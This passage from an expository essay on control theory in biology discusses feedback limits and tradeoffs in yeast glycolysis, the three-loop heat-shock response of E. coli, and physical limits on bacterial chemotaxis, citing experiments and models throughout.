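- *k* is the speed of the later reactions, which depends on how much enzyme the cell makes for them and how good that enzyme is.
- δ is a change in the cell's demand for ATP.

In these units, the normal ATP level and the normal demand both equal 1, so one unit of time is how long the rest of the cell takes to use as much ATP as the cell contains.

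### Steady error against stability

Suppose demand rises by a small amount δ and stays there. Once the system has settled, PFK and PK run at the same rate, and each round of the pathway yields a net one ATP, so both rates must rise by δ. Near the normal ATP level, PFK's rate changes by *a* − *h* for each unit change in ATP. ATP must therefore fall by δ/(*h* − *a*), which makes the steady error 1/(*h* − *a*) per unit of extra demand. With *a* = 1 and *h* = 3, a lasting 10 percent rise in demand lowers ATP by 5 percent. Stronger inhibition reduces the error, as a higher gain did for the car's speed controller.

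To find out how strong the inhibition can be, write Δ*x* and Δ*y* for small departures from the normal levels. They obey

dΔ*x*/d*t* = −*k*Δ*x* + (*a* − *h* + *g*)Δ*y*

dΔ*y*/d*t* = (*q* + 1)*k*Δ*x* + [*q*(*h* − *a*) − *g*(*q* + 1)]Δ*y* − δ

A linear system of two variables settles if it passes two tests on its four coefficients. The determinant, which here equals *k*(*h* − *a*), has to be positive. The sum of the two diagonal coefficients, *q*(*h* − *a*) − *g*(*q* + 1) − *k*, has to be negative. Together these give

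0 < *h* − *a* < [*k* + *g*(1 + *q*)]/*q*

If *h* is below *a*, ATP moves further and further from its steady state. If *h* exceeds the upper limit, the cell overcorrects and the model keeps oscillating. Since the steady-state error is 1/(*h* − *a*), a stable cell's error must be larger than *q*/[*k* + *g*(1 + *q*)].

Every way of lowering that floor has a drawback. A larger *k* requires more enzyme or better enzyme, and a larger *g* requires a PK with more elaborate regulation. Investing less ATP, a smaller *q*, would also lower the floor, but Chandra and colleagues count that as a loss of metabolic efficiency. The model therefore implies a tradeoff between the robustness of the ATP level to changes in demand and the efficiency of the machinery that maintains it.

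With *q* = *a* = 1, *k* = 3 and no inhibition of PK by ATP (*g* = 0), the model is stable only for *h* below 4, and the steady error stays above one third. Raising *g* to 1 raises the limit on *h* to 6 and lets the error fall to just above one fifth.

Inhibiting PK also protects the cell against variation in its enzymes. With *q* = *a* = 1, the model is stable for every positive *k* as long as *h* − 1 is less than 2*g*, so within this range enzyme levels can change, through regulation or by chance, without causing oscillations. Chandra and colleagues report that most estimates for real enzymes fall within this range.

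### What a better controller could and couldn't do

So far *h* has been constant, so PFK responds only to the current ATP level. A controller with some memory can reduce the steady error below the one-third floor, which applies only to constant feedback. For example, when *g* = 0 and *h* = 3, adding integral feedback, the kind that methylation provides in chemotaxis, eliminates the steady error and keeps the loop stable as long as the added gain is below 1.5.

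However, the addition also increases the largest swing in ATP that a rhythmic demand can cause. When demand swings by 10 percent at the worst frequency in each case, ATP swings by 16 percent without the addition and by 23 percent with an integral gain of 0.5.

The sensitivity function *S* measures this exchange by comparing, at each frequency, the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without feedback. Feedback shrinks the disturbance where *S* is below 1 and enlarges it where *S* is above 1. Under Bode's integral theorem in its ordinary form, the logarithm of *S*, added up over all frequencies, can't be negative. An engineer can often tolerate this limit by spreading the amplification thinly over very high frequencies, where few disturbances occur.

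Glycolysis has much less room for this, because its corrections first move ATP in the wrong direction. Suppose PFK suddenly speeds up and stays faster, with *q* = 1 and *k* = 3. If we ignore all other effects of ATP on the enzymes, ATP falls for about 0.23 time units and returns to its starting level only after about 0.53. Control theorists describe such a wrong-way response by a number called a zero, here *z* = *k*/*q*. Feedback can do little about disturbances that change considerably faster than *z*.

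The other number that matters is the unstable pole *p*, the rate at which a small deviation in ATP would grow if nothing inhibited PFK. It is the positive solution of

*p*² + [*k* + *g* + *q*(*a* + *g*)]*p* − *ka* = 0

Chandra and colleagues proved that, for any linear controller that acts on PFK in response to ATP and keeps the system stable,

(2/π) ∫ ln|*S*| × *z*/(*z*² + ω²) dω ≥ ln|(*z* + *p*)/(*z* − *p*)|

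where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero up. (They print 1/π in front, which is correct if the integral also covers negative frequencies.) The left side is a weighted average of the logarithm of *S*, with half the weight on frequencies below *z*. The amplification can therefore no longer hide at very high frequencies. And because the right side is positive, feedback has to amplify more than it suppresses. Chandra (2013), in *Limits and Tradeoffs in the Control of Autocatalytic Systems*, gives the proof in full.

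In the worked example, *z* is 3. With *g* = 0, the pole is at 0.65 and the bound is ln(3.65/2.35), or about 0.44. With *g* = 1, the pole is at 0.46 and the bound is about 0.31. Feedback would produce an average of 0.44 if it enlarged disturbances by 55 percent at every frequency, and an average of 0.31 if it enlarged them by 37 percent.

| *q* = *a* = 1, *k* = 3 | *g* = 0 | *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
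| Stable range of *h* | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Steady error with constant feedback is above | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unstable pole *p* | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Lowest possible weighted average of ln *S* | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Fall in ATP after a lasting 10 percent rise in demand, *h* = 3 | 5% | 5% |
| Largest swing in ATP when demand swings by 10 percent, *h* = 3 | 16% | 6% |

Constant feedback meets the bound exactly, so a more elaborate controller of PFK can move the amplification to frequencies where it does less harm but can't reduce the average amplification. Inhibiting PK does reduce the average, because it slows the runaway. In the last two rows of the table, adding this inhibition cuts the worst swing by almost two thirds and leaves the steady error unchanged.

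A second bound applies at the worst frequency. With any linear controller acting on PFK, there is some frequency at which a swing in demand moves ATP by at least *q*/(*k* + *qg*) times the size of that swing. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (Siami, Motee and colleagues, 2017) derives the same expression as a limit for the nonlinear equations, using a measure of total response over time. It also finds that better performance becomes harder to achieve as the chain of intermediate reactions gets longer. These limits all assume a controller that responds only after something changes, so a cell that can predict demand may do better. The randomness of reactions among small numbers of molecules imposes further limits, some of which are derived in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (Nakahira, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

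### Looking for oscillations in yeast

If the model is right, yeast should come closest to oscillating when *z* = *k*/*q* is small, for instance when the later enzymes are scarce. Chandra and colleagues tried to create that situation by growing baker's yeast on ethanol, starving it briefly, and then switching it abruptly to glucose, with cyanide to shut down respiration. In their measurements, yeast grown on ethanol had on average 17 percent less of one relevant enzyme and 29 percent less of another than yeast grown on glucose.

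In about 30 percent of the starved cells, NADH fluctuated for a while and then settled. The period matched the 36 seconds that others had measured in dense yeast suspensions. Cells grown on glucose didn't fluctuate. No cell oscillated persistently, even after heat shock or a shortage of amino acids, and Chandra and colleagues concluded that an intact single cell is rather robust.

The result agrees with the model better in direction than in size. To match the recordings, *k* has to be around 5 in cells grown on glucose and between 1 and 3 in the other cells, a drop of at least 40 percent. The two measured enzymes fell by less than that, although other enzymes may have fallen further. Changing the food and starving the cells also changes many things besides *k*.

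Experiments with yeast extracts support the same conclusion. When fresh extract and glucose flow through a stirred tank, NADH is steady at low flow rates, oscillates at intermediate ones and is steady again at high ones. Chandra reproduced this sequence by adding flow to the two-variable model, with *k* set to only 0.2 because an extract is dilute. *Reconstruction of a Self-sustaining System of Oscillating Glycolytic Reactions in Artificial Microreactors* lists three conditions for an extract to oscillate: the yeast must have used up its glucose and switched to ethanol, it must then have starved, and the sugar must arrive at a constant rate. The first two resemble the treatment that Chandra and colleagues chose on theoretical grounds.

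Two studies soon contradicted the conclusion about single cells. Gustavsson, Van Niekerk and colleagues (2012), in *Sustained glycolytic oscillations in individual isolated yeast cells*, held cells in place with focused laser beams inside a tiny flow chamber and saw sustained oscillations. According to Chandra, about 40 percent of the cells did this, and only within a certain range of flow rates and cyanide concentrations. She thinks the flow in her own experiments may have been too fast. Weber, Prokazov and colleagues (2012), in *Desynchronisation of Glycolytic Oscillations in Yeast Cell Populations*, also found individual cells oscillating in a related yeast, at densities as low as 100,000 cells per millilitre.

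Flow and cyanide matter because both remove acetaldehyde, a fermentation product that diffuses between cells and synchronises them. The two-variable model leaves out acetaldehyde, so Chandra built a seven-variable version that includes it and the NADH balance. In this version, a sparse population goes from steady to oscillating and back to steady as acetaldehyde removal speeds up. She searched for parameter values that made oscillations appear as cell density rose, so the model shows that such a mechanism could work, but not whether yeast uses it.

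The single-cell oscillations are evidence against the claim that intact cells always stay clear of the boundary, but not against the proposed cause. *Allosteric regulation of phosphofructokinase controls the emergence of glycolytic oscillations* (2014) again examined isolated cells and found that how strongly ATP and AMP act on PFK roughly predicts when a cell oscillates. But PFK isn't the only enzyme that affects the oscillations. *An experimental study of the regulation of glycolytic oscillations in yeast* (2013) found that deleting genes for an ATP-processing enzyme outside glycolysis inhibits them.

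### When glycolysis fails to start

Besides making a yeast cell oscillate, sudden glucose can leave its glycolysis stuck in an imbalanced state. In *Fatal attraction in glycolysis*, Van Heerden, Wortel and colleagues (2014) studied a mutant that can't grow on glucose because it can't make the storage sugar trehalose. In a detailed model of the mutant's glycolysis, the same enzymes could settle into either a normal stable state or one in which the early steps outran the later ones, so intermediates piled up while ATP and free phosphate stayed low. The starting concentrations determined which state a cell reached.

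The experiments confirmed this. About one mutant cell in a thousand started up normally, and its descendants were no better at it than other mutants, so the difference wasn't genetic. More surprisingly, 7 percent of normal cells also failed to start up.

Normal cells avoid the bad state mostly by wasting ATP. For a short time after glucose arrives, they divert up to 28 percent of it into making trehalose, which they then break down. This cycle slows the early steps and frees phosphate for the later ones. Van Heerden and colleagues speculate that cells could make start-up safer by running the cycle all the time, but that this would permanently lower their ATP and top speed.

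A rough calculation makes this plausible. Losing 7 percent of its cells sets a population back by about a tenth of a doubling. If permanent protection prevented every failure but slowed growth by 1 percent, it would set the population back by the same amount after ten or eleven doublings. Permanent protection would then be better only if sudden glucose came more often than once in that time. But nobody knows how much permanent protection would slow growth, or how often wild yeast meets a flood of glucose.

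A linear model can't reveal a failure of this kind or predict how large an oscillation grows, because it describes only small departures from one steady state. The full two-variable equations partly capture the failure. With *a* = 1 and *h* = 3, they have a second, unstable steady state at about half the normal ATP level. Below that level PFK runs too slowly to meet demand, so a large enough shock can make ATP collapse. But even the full equations leave out phosphate, which is central to the failure that Van Heerden and colleagues found.

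*Synergistic regulatory mechanisms in glycolysis revealed by pathway transplantation* (Knibbe, Boonekamp and colleagues, 2025) directly tested what the regulation of glycolysis is good for by replacing the glycolytic enzymes of baker's yeast with those of *Yarrowia lipolytica*, a yeast that lives where glucose is scarce and whose enzymes lack most of these controls. On galactose, which enters glycolysis more slowly than glucose, the altered yeast grew at 0.24 per hour, against 0.25 for the control strain. After a switch to glucose, it stopped growing for about three days, until mutants with a much less active first enzyme took over. Transplanting only PFK, PK and the first enzyme delayed growth by about 36 hours, while transplanting any one of them had little effect.

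These results support the view that much of the regulation makes cells robust to changes in their food supply. They don't show that this robustness puts cells at a disadvantage in steady conditions, since the yeast without the controls grew no faster on galactose. The comparison is rough, because several of the transplanted enzymes worked poorly in their new host.

The transplants also expose a weakness in the minimal model, which has a stable steady state only if ATP inhibits PFK strongly (*h* > *a*). Yeast with the *Yarrowia* PFK, which only a later intermediate inhibits strongly, grew on glucose at 98 percent of the normal rate. An extended model can allow for this. If an intermediate inhibits PFK with strength *f*, the condition becomes *h* + *fg* > *a*, which a cell can satisfy with little or no inhibition of PFK by ATP. So it seems more certain that the cell needs some kind of feedback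 than that it needs inhibition by ATP in particular.

### Side effect or useful rhythm?

Several researchers have proposed that oscillation saves free energy, or that it keeps ATP high relative to its spent form, ADP. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* treats the effect on ATP as established. *Enzyme oscillation can enhance the thermodynamic efficiency of cellular metabolism* (2015) attributes the energy saving to timing. The free energy that a reaction wastes is its rate times its driving force. If both rise and fall by 50 percent around their averages, and one peaks when the other is lowest, the average waste is 12.5 percent lower than in a steady state with the same averages.

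That argument shows that an oscillating cell could be efficient, but it doesn't show that selection made cells oscillate. A cell also needs enough ATP to get through the troughs, and Chandra and colleagues note that even a temporary shortage can kill it. In heart muscle, glycolytic oscillations may contribute to irregular heartbeats.

Kim and Hyeon (2021), in *Thermodynamic optimality of glycolytic oscillations*, suggest instead that cells need a precise period and obtain it while producing little entropy. A physical law called the thermodynamic uncertainty relation sets the minimum entropy an oscillator must produce per cycle for a given precision. This minimum is twice Boltzmann's constant, divided by the ratio of the period's variance to the square of its mean. An oscillator whose period has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the mean must therefore produce at least 20,000 times Boltzmann's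 constant per cycle. In their model of PFK, across the biologically relevant range of conditions, entropy production was lowest for periods of five to ten minutes.

This fits the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, which release insulin in pulses, better than it fits yeast, whose intact cells take about half a minute per cycle. Kim and Hyeon also find that glycolysis operates near the edge of the oscillating region. Chandra and colleagues would expect that too, so the finding doesn't help decide between the explanations.

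The two kinds of explanation can also both be right. *Untangling energy metabolism* (Gross, 2011) describes how Eva Gehrmann and colleagues analysed a whole class of glycolysis models at once. They found that inhibition of PFK steadies ATP but can cause oscillations when a lot of energy flows into the cell. They concluded that the oscillations probably began as a by-product, and that cells may later have used them, perhaps to signal to their neighbours that they are well fed.

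For yeast, the side-effect account is the most convincing of these. Most of the experiments that produce oscillations involve starved cells, blocked respiration or broken cells. *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions* lists whether the oscillations occur in natural conditions as an open question. If yeast seldom or never shows this rhythm in the wild, selection is unlikely to have favoured it.

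But the same evidence would fit a frozen accident. Evolution could remove an accident without making the cell worse in other ways, whereas Chandra and colleagues claim that a cell can avoid oscillating only by devoting more resources to enzymes or by holding ATP less steady. They propose altering the feedbacks by mutation as a future experiment. If they are right, strains that never oscillate and still keep ATP steady should have more enzyme or more complex enzymes, and should grow more slowly where demand hardly changes. If the oscillation is useful in itself, these strains should do worse even when the extra enzyme is no burden.

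## Why does the response to heat use several control loops?

A protein works only while it stays folded in the right shape. When the temperature jumps, some of a cell's proteins unfold within seconds, and if they stay unfolded for long they clump together. *E. coli* responds by making more heat-shock proteins. Most of these are chaperones, which help unfolded proteins refold, or proteases, which cut up damaged ones.

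A single temperature sensor could switch these proteins on, but *E. coli* controls them in three ways at once. The heat-shock response is therefore a good test of Csete and Doyle's hypothesis that most biological complexity serves robustness. Doyle took part in two of the main attempts to explain the response.

*Surviving heat shock* (El-Samad, Kurata and colleagues, 2005) cites measurements showing that heat-shock proteins make up about 2 percent of *E. coli*'s protein at 30°C and 20 to 25 percent at 46°C, close to the highest temperature at which it can grow. If a cell at 30°C always carried the larger amount, about a fifth of its protein would be unneeded. By the two-for-one rule for useless protein, this would slow growth by more than a third, and the rule probably underestimates the effect of so large a burden. Making the proteins on demand avoids most of this slowdown, but the cell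 then has to detect the heat quickly, make roughly the right amount, and stop.

### Three controls on one protein

All three mechanisms act on a protein called sigma-32. To copy a gene into messenger RNA, the cell's RNA polymerase needs a sigma factor, a protein that guides it to the start of the gene. Sigma-70 guides it to the genes for ordinary growth, and sigma-32 guides it to the 50 to 100 heat-shock genes. Sigma-32 is scarce. *Mechanism of protonophores-mediated induction of heat-shock response in Escherichia coli* reports 10 to 30 copies per cell at 30°C, while the chaperones number about 10,000.

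The first mechanism is feedforward. At low temperatures, the messenger RNA for sigma-32 folds back on itself and blocks the site where ribosomes start to read it. Heat melts this fold, so ribosomes make more sigma-32. The RNA responds directly to temperature, before damage builds up.

The second mechanism is feedback on the activity of sigma-32. Chaperones, chiefly DnaK and its partner DnaJ, bind sigma-32 as well as unfolded proteins, and sigma-32 can't work while bound to one. After a heat shock, unfolded proteins occupy the chaperones, which leaves sigma-32 free to switch on the genes for more chaperones. Once the cell has chaperones to spare, they bind sigma-32 again and chaperone production falls.

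The third is feedback on the stability of sigma-32. FtsH, a protease that is itself a heat-shock protein, destroys half of the sigma-32 in about a minute, but it needs the chaperones DnaK and DnaJ to do this efficiently. For the first five minutes after a rise in temperature, sigma-32 lasts much longer, probably because unfolded proteins occupy the chaperones or FtsH itself.

Together these mechanisms raise the amount of sigma-32 15- to 20-fold within about five minutes. Over the next 20 to 30 minutes, it falls to a new steady level. A rough calculation shows why the cell needs both faster production and slower destruction to get such a steep rise. With a half-life of one minute, a cell replaces about 69 percent of its sigma-32 every minute. If heat quadrupled production but destruction continued at its usual rate, sigma-32 would level off at four times its starting amount. If destruction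 stopped but production stayed at its original rate, sigma-32 would reach 4.5 times its starting amount after five minutes. With both changes, it would reach 15 times its starting amount in the same five minutes.

### Adding the loops one at a time

El-Samad and colleagues built a model of this circuit with 31 equations and 27 rate parameters. They took some parameters from the literature and tuned the rest until the model matched the levels of sigma-32 and chaperones at low temperature. They kept the parameter sets that also reproduced the response to heat, then used data from mutants to choose among them.

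They then compared the full circuit with simpler ones that had the same levels of sigma-32, chaperones and unfolded proteins at low temperature, so that any difference after a heat shock came from the design.

The simplest design had only the heat-sensitive RNA and no feedback, which engineers call an open loop. The simulated cell refolded its proteins acceptably well, but the design did not correct for errors in its parts. If the cell made chaperones 20 percent too fast, it ended up with 20 percent too many, even at low temperature. At high temperature, it also accumulated far more chaperones than a cell with feedback, for about the same number of folded proteins.

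Letting chaperones bind sigma-32 corrected both faults. Surplus chaperones now reduced further chaperone production, which made the circuit much more robust to variation in its components and more efficient after a shock.

Adding the destruction of sigma-32 by FtsH made refolding faster and reduced random variation. With FtsH under this control, the number of DnaK molecules averaged about 8,950 with a standard deviation of 1,500, compared with a standard deviation of 2,700 in a version that destroyed sigma-32 at a constant rate. The loop steadies the number because a chance surplus of chaperones both inactivates sigma-32 and speeds up its destruction. The synthetic controller of Aoki and colleagues, in contrast, increased variation.

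Although the chaperones in the two feedbacks already detect unfolded proteins, the heat-sensitive RNA contributes by, in effect, changing the set point with the temperature. When El-Samad and colleagues disabled it in the model, sigma-32 rose less, the cell made too few chaperones, and refolding was incomplete and slightly late. Weaker destruction of sigma-32 could make up the shortfall, but the cell would then carry unneeded heat-shock proteins at low temperature too. The only experimental support El-Samad and colleagues could cite was unpublished results that partly confirmed these predictions.

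Observations of another bacterium fit the idea that sensing temperature directly is useful. *Genetic and phenotypic characterization of the heat shock response in Pseudomonas putida* reports that warming the cells from 30 to 33°C sharply increased the activity of heat-shock genes, even though such a small change should unfold few proteins. However, according to the study, RNA melting probably cannot explain the whole effect.

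Rapid turnover of sigma-32 also speeds up the response. When El-Samad and colleagues cut both its production and its destruction fivefold, its steady level stayed the same but the response slowed. In the rough calculation above, a half-life of five minutes instead of one would give less than a fourfold rise after five minutes. To respond quickly, the cell therefore uses energy to constantly make and destroy the protein.

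### Other designs that work

The 2005 comparison relied mostly on one set of parameters. Kurata, El-Samad and colleagues (2006) searched a wide range of parameter sets in *Module-Based Analysis of Robustness Tradeoffs in the Heat Shock Response System*. They defined yield as the fraction of proteins that are folded, and efficiency as the fraction of chaperones at work on unfolded proteins. Among versions of each design with a yield above 0.9 and an efficiency above 0.85, they compared how fast the versions recovered and how sensitive they were to changes in their parts.

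Under these rules, the open-loop design did much worse than before. Only one combination of the varied parameters met both requirements, and it took 80 minutes to recover. The efficiency requirement explains the delay. Growth dilutes chaperones by only about 3 percent a minute, so a cell that makes them just fast enough to sustain the right final level needs 23 minutes to get halfway there. A cell with feedback can make them much faster at first and then cut back. The open-loop design in the earlier study had recovered acceptably because it was allowed to make too many chaperones.

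No loop improved every aspect of the response. Tighter binding between chaperones and sigma-32 made the number of chaperones much less sensitive to errors in their production but left slightly fewer proteins folded. Adding the FtsH loop to the chaperone loop sped up the response but made the number of chaperones slightly more sensitive to these errors.

The search also found a good alternative that has the heat-sensitive RNA and the chaperone loop but not the FtsH loop. It responded about as fast as the full design if the cell kept much more sigma-32. Chaperones hold this stock inactive until heat draws them away, so the cell doesn't have to wait for new sigma-32. A large stock also reduces random variation, because chance matters less when there are many molecules.

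Some bacteria appear to use this alternative. In *Proteus mirabilis*, a close relative of *E. coli*, Kurata and colleagues report that the level of sigma-32 is already high at 30°C and hardly changes with heat, and that feedback does not control its destruction. *E. coli* does something similar in a separate response to damaged proteins in its outer layers. Each cell has about 5,000 copies of the sigma factor for that response, and a membrane protein keeps them inactive until the cell needs them.

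These alternatives weaken any claim that *E. coli*'s design is the one best solution. Removing a loop from a working circuit shows that this circuit depends on it, but not that every good circuit would need it. A lineage that started with plentiful sigma-32 might never have gained anything by adding the loop. Kurata and colleagues suggest that the constraints of its evolution may have steered *E. coli* towards one of many workable designs, but they also argue that the loops are unlikely to be evolutionary accidents. These views are compatible because each loop can be useful in *E. coli*'s circuit even if history determined which circuit it has.

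The alternatives may require the cell to make different amounts of protein, though. If a cell has 30 copies of sigma-32 with a half-life of one minute, it has to make about 21 a minute, or roughly 830 in a 40-minute generation. That is about 0.04 percent of the two million protein molecules in the model cell. A stable stock of 5,000 copies would be 0.25 percent, which would slow growth by about half a percent under the two-for-one rule. Selection could easily act on a difference that large over thousands of generations. But nobody has measured how much sigma-32 *E. coli* would need without the FtsH loop, so the estimate shows only that the existing design could be somewhat better.

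More distant species help show which features of the response are common and which are peculiar to *E. coli*. *Reconstruction of regulatory and metabolic pathways in metal-reducing δ-proteobacteria* describes a second widespread bacterial mechanism, in which a protein called HrcA blocks heat-shock genes. Heat makes HrcA detach from the DNA. Some bacteria have both HrcA and sigma-32. *Robust Heat Shock Response in Chlamydia* describes a bacterium that responds strongly to heat without a typical heat-shock sigma factor.

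The chaperone loop is much more widespread than the FtsH loop. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Modeling the Heat-Shock Response* (Ranawade, Sharma and Levine, 2022) reports some form of the chaperone loop in bacteria, yeast, plants and animals, but feedback through destruction of the regulator only in bacteria. Instead of sigma-32, yeast and animals use a regulator that has no counterpart in *E. coli*. Finding the same loop built from different parts is stronger evidence that the loop is useful than finding the same parts inherited from a common ancestor. The comparison therefore supports the usefulness of the chaperone loop more strongly than that of *E. coli*'s particular combination of three controls.

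### How close is the circuit to the best compromise?

Even if many designs are workable, evolution may have tuned the existing one well. El Samad, Khammash and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Performance of the Heat-Shock Gene Regulatory Network*, examined this with the same basic model. They gave each simulated response two costs, one for unfolded proteins and one for chaperones, and searched for the parameters that made

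∫ *U*² d*t* + α ∫ *C*² d*t*

as small as possible. Here *U* is the amount of unfolded protein, *C* is the amount of chaperone, and α sets how heavily chaperones count. Repeating the search for many values of α traces out a Pareto curve, a set of compromises in which neither cost can fall without the other rising.

The model with its normal parameters lay close to this curve. Most randomly chosen parameter sets lay far from it, so the result doesn't follow from the form of the equations alone. According to the analysis, the heat-shock response is nearly optimal for some weighting of the two costs.

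That is a fairly weak conclusion. Every point on the curve is optimal for some α, and no independent evidence shows which α applies to a real cell. Random parameters are also an easy standard to beat, because any circuit that selection had made merely adequate would probably outperform most of them. And since the search varied the parameters of only one design, it can't show that the design is the best one. El Samad and colleagues planned to calculate separate curves for cells without FtsH or without the heat-sensitive RNA, which would have been more informative about the loops.

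Chauhan, Das and Sharma (2026), in *Synergies and trade-offs in the heat shock response mechanism*, repeated the comparison of designs with a newer model and again found that the full circuit recovered fastest. They could make the simpler designs equally fast by increasing production, but each chaperone then did less good.

Chauhan and colleagues also found that the controls can interfere with one another. Producing sigma-32 faster speeds up recovery only to a point, after which the extra sigma-32 ties up chaperones that unfolded proteins need. The fastest recovery in the model took 2.4 minutes, compared with 3.1 minutes with *E. coli*'s normal parameters. The normal circuit thus trades a little speed for more efficient use of its chaperones, and they think evolution tuned it for this balance.

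To find the best region, they multiplied a score for speed by a score for the benefit per chaperone. They point out that this index depends on the range of parameters they chose and does not measure biological success. None of these studies measured fitness. Their measures of efficiency also include only chaperones and leave out the resources used to constantly make and destroy sigma-32. This omission favours the FtsH loop, but it makes little difference if the rough estimate of 0.04 percent is about right.

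### The missing step at the membrane

The models also rest on many uncertain numbers. In their parameter table, Kurata and colleagues mark eight of the fifteen entries outside the three control mechanisms as assumed. One of these is the rate at which proteins unfold, which the model doubles to represent heat. Ranawade and colleagues warn that a model with too many adjustable parameters can fit the data even if it is completely wrong.

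Later experiments showed that the models lacked an important step. Biologists already knew of mutations in sigma-32 that made it both too abundant and too active in living cells. Yet in a test tube, FtsH destroyed the mutant protein and chaperones inactivated it as well as the normal one. Lim, Miyazaki and colleagues (2013), in *Heat Shock Transcription Factor σ32 Co-opts the Signal Recognition Particle*, explained this difference by showing that sigma-32 has to reach the cell's inner membrane before either feedback can work properly. The signal recognition particle, which normally brings newly made membrane proteins there, carries it. Miyazaki, Yura and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel SRP Recognition Sequence in the Homeostatic Control Region*, showed that this particle binds the region of sigma-32 where the mutations lie.

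Lim and colleagues disrupted the delivery in two ways, by mutating sigma-32 and by reducing the amount of the particle's receptor. They then attached sigma-32 to the membrane artificially. The values below are relative to normal cells, and a dash means the level was too uncertain to give.

| Cells | Amount of sigma-32 | Activity of sigma-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No FtsH | 32 | 3.1 |
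| Mutant sigma-32 | 11 | 6.7 |
| Mutant sigma-32, attached to membrane | – | 1.3 |
| Less receptor | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Less receptor, sigma-32 attached to membrane | – | 0.7 |

Attaching sigma-32 to the membrane returned its activity to about normal and relieved the slow growth of both kinds of defective cell, which suggests that excess sigma-32 activity had been harming them. The row for cells without FtsH shows the chaperone loop acting in real bacteria. These cells had 32 times the normal amount of sigma-32 but only three times the normal activity, because chaperones kept most of the sigma-32 inactive.

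The discovery probably doesn't overturn the roles the models gave the two feedback loops, since both still operate once sigma-32 reaches the membrane. But it adds an input that the models lack. If the signal recognition particle is occupied with membrane proteins, less sigma-32 may reach the membrane, and the response can begin before many unfolded proteins have built up. The 2005 model matched its data, including data from mutants, without a membrane step, so its good fit didn't prove that the mechanism was complete. The 2026 model still lacks this step.

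The models also omit other components. *RNase III Participates in the Adaptation to Temperature Shock and Oxidative Stress* found that the messenger RNA for sigma-32 became 3.5 times as abundant within 15 minutes of a heat shock, but only 1.8 times as abundant in cells without RNase III, an enzyme that cuts RNA. According to *“Metabolic burden” explained*, full activation of the heat response also depends on the cell's general stress response when proteins misfold because of errors in their synthesis rather than heat.

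Experiments on real cells show more directly what the circuit is for, but they give less evidence about why it has this particular form. *Takashi Yura* (Bukau, 2023), an obituary of the geneticist, describes his finding that proteins clump together on a massive scale in cells without sigma-32, and that making extra GroEL and DnaK, two of the main chaperones, suppresses the clumping. Having enough chaperones can therefore make up for at least part of what a cell loses along with sigma-32. The result doesn't show how much growth such a cell loses at temperatures where it doesn't need the extra chaperones.

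A more decisive experiment would give *E. coli* the kind of control found in *Proteus*, with a large, stable stock of sigma-32 that chaperones hold inactive. Researchers would have to let the altered strain evolve for a while so that its other parts could adjust, then grow it in competition with normal cells at both steady and changing temperatures. If the altered strain still lost, the extra loop would itself be an advantage to *E. coli*. If it did equally well, the loop would look more like one of several solutions that evolution happened to reach.

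## How close do cells come to the limits?

A theorem holds for every circuit that meets its assumptions, even one that works badly. In *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, Kong and Liu (2026) derived a limit on how steady, sensitive and fast a feedback circuit can be at once. They then simulated circuits with 100,000 random parameter sets. None broke the limit, and some came very close to it, although nobody had designed or selected them.

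Obeying a limit is therefore not evidence of good design, and operating near one is evidence only where ordinary alternatives fall well short of it. In the glycolysis model, for instance, any constant feedback that keeps ATP stable meets one of the limits exactly, even feedback so strong that ATP is about to oscillate.

A theoretical limit can explain a real cell's performance only if the theorem's assumptions describe the cell and the cell operates close to the limit. If the cell falls far short, something else must be limiting its performance. Biologists have checked both conditions for chemotaxis, and the result contradicts a view held for nearly fifty years.

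### Counting molecules

A swimming bacterium detects an attractant through molecules that happen to drift into its receptors. In 1977, Berg and Purcell worked out in *Physics of Chemoreception* how accurately a cell could measure a concentration this way. If a cell counts *n* molecules, chance alone makes the count vary by about √*n*, so the relative error is about 1/√*n*. To halve the error, the cell has to count four times as many molecules, which requires more time, a larger cell or faster diffusion. Adding receptors helps little once they cover a small fraction of the surface, because they already catch nearly as many molecules as full coverage would.

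Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* that about 120,000 aspartate molecules reach *E. coli*'s receptors each second at a concentration of 1 micromolar. Over a one-second run, a perfect counter could measure the average concentration to within 0.3 percent.

Finding the right direction is harder, because the cell has to compare the earlier part of the run with the later part. If the concentration rises by 10 percent per millimetre and the cell swims straight up the gradient at 20 micrometres per second, the average concentration rises by only 0.1 percent from the first half of the run to the second. The random error in the comparison is about 0.6 percent, so even a perfect counter would often get the direction wrong.

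Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must measure the change in concentration during a single run with an error smaller than the change itself. They calculated how long a run must last to allow this, found that real runs last slightly longer, and concluded that the bacterium's sensing is nearly optimal. This conclusion became standard. Bialek and Setayeshgar, for example, wrote in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* that chemotaxis "is limited directly by molecule counting noise".

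But a cell can climb a gradient without being right on every run. Its progress adds up over many runs, so it only needs its runs in the right direction to last slightly longer on average. Berg and Purcell's condition, expressed as a signal-to-noise ratio, requires a value above 16/3. Mattingly and colleagues simulated cells that still climbed at a ratio of 0.15, about 35 times lower. The argument that bacteria operate near the physical limit on counting therefore fails, although the limit itself still holds.

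### How much information a cell uses

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, had already asked how fast a cell could climb with the information it has. They measured information in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether the cell is heading up or down the gradient. For a cell that runs and tumbles in a shallow gradient, they proved that

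*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub> ≤ *F* × √(0.69 × *I* / 12*D*<sub>rot</sub>)

Here *v* is the average speed up the gradient, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the swimming speed, and *I* is the information the cell gets, in bits per second. *D*<sub>rot</sub> measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. *F* is between 0 and 1, depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles, and is about 0.53 for a typical *E. coli*.

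Because climbing speed grows with the square root of the information rate, a cell can climb at 6 percent of its swimming speed with only a hundredth of a bit per second. It would need about a hundred times as much information to determine before every tumble whether the concentration was rising.

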